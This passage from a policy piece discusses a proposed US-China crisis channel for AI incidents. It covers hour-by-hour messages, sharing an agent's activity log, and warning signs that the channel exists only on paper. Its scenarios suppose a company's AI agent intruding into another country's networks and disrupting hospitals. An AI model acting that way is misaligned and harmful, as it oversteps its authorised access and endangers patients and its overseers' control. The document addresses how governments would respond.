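| 24 | Chinese leaders are discussing how to respond | The United States sends the agent's activity log and says which government agencies have confirmed that they did not order the intrusion | The leaders have only an American network address and a public denial |

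The message at hour 4 helps the patients most, but the log at hour 24 is the best protection against retaliation because China can compare it with the hospitals' own records. China may still suspect a spy operation, but it would have to explain why the operators revealed a program that the technicians had missed.

The American office cannot honestly rule out a secret operation at hour 4, because the State Department may not know about one. The office needs an agreed way to ask the intelligence agencies and a deadline for their answer. If the agencies refuse to reply, the office should say only what the company has established.

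If a Chinese company's AI agent had disrupted hospitals in Ohio, the message at hour 4 would be the hardest to get, because a Chinese duty officer would have to tell Washington that a Chinese company was responsible, perhaps before any leader had heard about it. Beijing could approve the form's wording in advance, so that the officer only had to fill it in. Without that approval, the Americans might get an acknowledgement at hour 2¼ and then nothing for days.

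### Signs that the channel exists only on paper

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without capable agencies, the leaders' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process". Outsiders will rarely see the messages, since governments keep most crisis communications secret, but officials in either capital can look for these signs:

- Neither government can name the office responsible or the person on duty tonight.
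- The two sides have announced the channel several times but never agreed on what an incident is.
- Nobody has sent a test message for a month, or tests outside office hours go unanswered.
- Companies have no duty to report, so the office learns of incidents from the press.
- The duty officer needs a minister's permission to send even a first alert.
- Messages get an acknowledgement but no answer by the promised time.
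- One side suspends the channel when a dispute over chips or Taiwan gets worse.

Journalists and legislators can check some of this too. They can ask whether the office has a budget and staff, and whether any rule requires companies to report to it. When news breaks that one country's AI agent has entered a network in the other, they can also ask whether the victim's government heard about it through the channel before the press reported it.
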